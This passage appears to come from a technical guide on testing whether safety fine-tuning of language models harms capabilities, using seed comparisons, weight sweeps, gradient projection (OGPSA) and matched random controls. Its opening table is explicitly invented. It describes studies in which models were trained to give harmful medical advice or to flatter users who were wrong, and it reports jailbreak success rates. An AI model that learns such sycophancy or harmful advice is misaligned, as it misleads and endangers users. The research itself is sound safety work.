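The following numbers are invented. A developer trains the three branches with five seeds each and tests every model on the same mathematics problems and harmful requests. Runs with the same seed use the same data order.

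| Seed | Mathematics, capability only (%) | Mathematics, both (%) | Difference | Refusals, safety only (%) | Refusals, both (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 2.2 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 1.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 69.4 | 2.6 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 1.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 2.7 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
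| Mean | 71.1 | 69.1 | 2.0 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 0.3 |

The differences in mathematics have a standard deviation of 0.71. For five seeds, the 95% confidence interval is

$$2.0\pm2.776\cdot\frac{0.71}{\sqrt5}=2.0\pm0.9,$$

or 1.1 to 2.9 points. Safety training therefore interferes with mathematics at these settings. For refusals, the same calculation gives an interval of −0.5 to 1.1 points. The developer can't conclude that there is no interference with safety, only that it is unlikely to be much above 1 point. If a loss of 1 point would matter, the test needs more seeds.

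A single seed could have been misleading, because seed 2 alone suggests that capability training improves safety, while seed 1 alone suggests that it damages safety. Three seeds with the same spread as the five would have given an interval of 0.2 to 3.8 points for mathematics, which is too wide to show whether the loss is trivial or serious.

The intervals account for variation between training runs, but not for the choice of test problems. With 1,000 problems and accuracy near 70%, that choice adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to each score. Much of this error cancels when the branches are compared, because they answer the same problems, but a different set of problems could still give a somewhat different result.

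### Sweeping the loss weights

The combined branch uses only one safety weight, and a different weight might have removed the 2-point loss. To find out, the developer repeats the combined run at several weights and learning rates and plots each model's safety score against its capability score. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* uses the standard definition of dominance, in which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

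If some combined run matches both single-objective branches, the earlier loss came from a poor choice of settings. If every run that is as safe as the safety-only branch is worse at mathematics than the mathematics-only branch, changing the weights and learning rates doesn't remove the interference, though a different method might.

Weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose training could produce three models, with safety and capability losses of $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$. None dominates another. With weights that add up to 1, either the first or the second model always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, while the third always has 0.6. A sweep over the weights that trained to the minimum each time would therefore never find the third model.

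*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* also defines a local version of a trade-off, a point where no small step improves every objective. With two nonzero gradients, this happens only when they point in exactly opposite directions. Even at a cosine of $-0.9$, some small step improves both objectives.

*Selective Generalization* tests seven methods and plots most of them in this way. In its first experiment, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters learned to give harmful medical advice, while about 300 examples of good behaviour were meant to keep it aligned on every other subject. The "capability" was the share of bad answers to medical questions. Mixing in the good examples either failed to keep the model aligned or made it worse at its task. A penalty on divergence from the original model and direct preference optimisation gave the best frontiers. Longer training with the divergence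 penalty improved the trade-off further, so the frontier also depends on when training stops.

The second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the model learned to agree with users, even when they were wrong about other subjects. The examples meant to prevent this showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to false claims, but the 95% intervals over six seeds were wide, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

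Projection also appeared on that plot as a single point, while other methods had curves, because it had no obvious setting to vary. Removing only part of the conflict, for example a quarter, half or three quarters of it, would give projection a curve as well.

### Comparing methods at equal gain

A method can look safe because it has taught the model very little, just as a run with a low learning rate can. Saving many checkpoints lets a developer compare the methods' safety at the same capability gain.

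Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six ways of fine-tuning small models with LoRA at equal numbers of training tokens:

- ordinary fine-tuning
- direct preference optimisation
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary loss
- inoculation prompting, where half of the training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model links that behaviour to being asked for it
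- conditional fine-tuning, which marks examples with a control label
- ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on divergence from the original model

After 800,000 tokens of training on school mathematics, ORPO had the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 8.7%, with 60.0% accuracy. Inoculation prompting had a jailbreak rate of 9.3%, with 73.5% accuracy. Inoculation prompting might well be safer at equal capability, since its run may have passed 60% accuracy at an earlier checkpoint with fewer successful attacks.

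The averages over all training lengths differ from the results of the longest runs. On school mathematics, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 11.5% with the divergence penalty. The 95% intervals extend 1.0 to 1.6 points either way. By this measure, two of the methods that Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend for limiting the damage did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, all six methods averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping intervals.

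The comparison was also less closely matched than it appears. The preference methods trained on unsafe answers as rejected examples, which gave them safety information that ordinary fine-tuning did not receive. All six methods used the same learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, and the comparison included only one strength of the divergence penalty, so tuning each method separately could change their ranking.

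The choice of safety test also affects where a method falls on the frontier. Inoculation prompting limited jailbreaks in the longest runs, but models trained with it drifted about as much as ordinarily fine-tuned models on questionnaires about manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits.

### Projection as an experiment

Once a branch comparison has found a performance loss on one objective, the developer can use gradient projection to test whether conflicting gradients caused it. The developer repeats the combined or safety run, removing the part of the gradient suspected of causing the conflict at every step. If the performance loss shrinks while the other objective improves as much as before, the removed part probably caused it.

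Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed example for safety training. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), computes one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. It turns the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and removes both from each safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-(g_s\cdot u_1)\,u_1-(g_s\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

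The program recomputes the directions every 30 steps when training on written refusals and every 5 steps when training on preference pairs. It removes the overlap whether the safety step would have harmed or improved the general skill, so it can also discard helpful effects.

The table shows the results after training on refusals and then on preference pairs. Jailbreak resistance is a score out of 100, and the other columns are percentages.

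| Model | Training | Jailbreak resistance | Toxic prompts refused | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.33 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.53 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.03 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.28 | 43.3 |
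| Llama-3.1-8B | With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.28 | 57.7 |

On Qwen, projection recovered almost all the lost ability to follow instructions, with little change in safety. On Llama, it recovered 14 of the 24 lost points, but the model also refused fewer toxic prompts, so part of the recovery may come from weaker safety training.

Sun and colleagues average the percentage change from the original model's score on each of ten tests. Projection raised this average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. Tests with tiny starting scores dominate the average because it uses percentage changes. On Qwen, SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points, although accuracy on it rose only from 0.53% to 3.03%. The recovery in instruction following is more convincing.

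Another baseline, which averages the parameters of the original model and the safety-trained one, allows a rough comparison at equal safety. After training on refusals only, ordinary Qwen had a jailbreak resistance of 90.5 and followed 57.3% of instructions, while the averaged model had a resistance of 66.7 and followed 61.7%. A straight line between these two results gives about 58% at a resistance of 87.4, the level that Qwen reached with projection. The projected model followed 63.0%, about 5 points more.

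The projection took less time than adding general data. Training on refusals took 1 hour 49 minutes normally, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples added.

#### The random control

Projection shortens and rotates the gradient, and either change could protect general skills by slowing safety training. The control run changes the gradient by the same amount but in an unrelated direction. Zhang and colleagues found that removing any large part of the gradient also reduces learning somewhat.

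Removing an equal number of random directions isn't a fair control. Two random directions among 7 billion parameters contain about three ten-billionths of a gradient's squared length, so removing them changes nothing. The control has to match the size of the change instead. If the projection removes a fraction $c^2$ of the squared length, a matched control gradient is

$$g_{\text{control}}=(1-c^2)\,g_s+c\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\|g_s\|\,r,$$

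where $r$ is a random direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to $g_s$. This gradient has the same length as the projected one and makes the same angle with the original. With $c=0.3$, both are 95% as long as $g_s$ and point about 17 degrees away from it. A stricter control would take $r$ from gradients on unrelated text, since a purely random direction has little effect on a large model.

The main OGPSA experiments have no random control, but two variations are close to one. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on preference pairs, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.17% with only the truthfulness direction removed, 1.94% with only the helpfulness direction removed, and 1.57% with neither removed. The choice of direction therefore matters, although the two removals may have differed in size.

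In the other variation, the program computed both directions once and never updated them. SimpleQA accuracy was then 1.50% after training on preference pairs and 1.02% after training on refusals, compared with 3.35% and 3.61% with regular updates. Removing the two outdated directions gave almost no protection on this test. This suggests that not just any projection would have worked, but the outdated directions may have overlapped less with the safety gradient, so that the program also removed less of it. The results also have no error ranges.

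Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran random controls on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's parameters from those of its aligned version and found the strongest directions of the difference in each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, harmful answers or a mixture, and either kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions or removed it. One control used randomly chosen singular directions of the same difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix. The tests covered 1% to 99% of the directions in each matrix. For the same number of directions, the strongest directions and both controls held nearly equal shares of the update's squared length, so the controls were well matched.

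The strongest alignment directions affected training more than random ones did, but they affected useful and harmful training alike. When the researchers kept 75% of the directions of a harmful update to the smallest Llama model, the model scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 with the strongest directions, and 3.55 and 3.56 with the two controls. With mixed training data, removing the strongest directions reduced mathematical accuracy faster than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Without the controls, the fall in harmfulness could have looked like proof that the directions were specific to safety.

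Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no separate safety subspace exists, but the results for their largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit this less well. Keeping the strongest half of the directions in its mixed update gave a harmfulness score of 1.60, compared with 1.46 and 1.48 for the controls, while mathematical accuracy was 75% or 76% in every case. The strongest directions therefore carried extra harmfulness without extra mathematical skill, though the gap is small and has no error range. The experiments also tested only fixed directions on finished updates, so they don't rule out a benefit from methods like OGPSA, which projects each gradient away from directions it keeps recomputing.

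Measuring the geometry of weight changes can't replace control runs. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA changed the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the model's main ones, and concluded that this preserves general skills. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But when Sun and colleagues used LoRA for both stages of safety training, the share of instructions followed fell from 64.3% to 29.4% on Qwen and from 67.3% to 16.8% on Llama. Their learning rate for LoRA was 100 times the rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but only a sweep of learning rates would show whether this one was too high.

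### Verdicts for different patterns of results

In the table below, the cosine is the noise-corrected value from several checkpoints. The branch difference comes from runs with equal exposure, several seeds and a tuned learning rate, unless otherwise noted. A "clear loss" means the whole confidence interval lies above zero, and a "negligible" difference means the whole interval lies below the smallest loss the developer cares about.

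| Combined loss | Cosine | Branch difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Any | Not measured | Training is stable; interference is unknown |
| Smooth | Zero or positive | Negligible | No interference that matters at these settings |
| Smooth | Negative | Negligible | The gradients conflict, but the final result doesn't suffer |
| Smooth | Negative | Clear loss | Interference; conflict is a likely cause, which projection with a matched control can test |
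| Smooth | Zero or positive | Clear loss | Interference; look for curvature, unequal gradient lengths, drift, or conflict at unmeasured checkpoints |
| Jagged | Zero or positive | Negligible | Unstable steps or unusual batches, without interference that matters |
| Jagged | Negative | Negligible | The conflict may roughen the curve, but it does no lasting damage that matters |
| Jagged | Any | Clear loss at a shared learning rate, negligible after tuning | The learning rate caused the loss |
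| Jagged | Negative | Clear loss after tuning | Interference; conflict may explain both the loss and the jagged curve |
| Any | Any | Clear loss when safety data replace capability data, negligible when they are added | Reduced exposure, not interference |
| Any | Any | Equally large loss with harmless filler in place of safety data | The cause is not specific to safety |
| Any | Any | Interval includes both zero and a loss that matters | Undecided; run more seeds |
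| Any | Any | Combined run clearly better on both objectives | The objectives help each other |
| Any | Any | Clear loss at every weight and learning rate tried | A trade-off for this method, which another method might still avoid |
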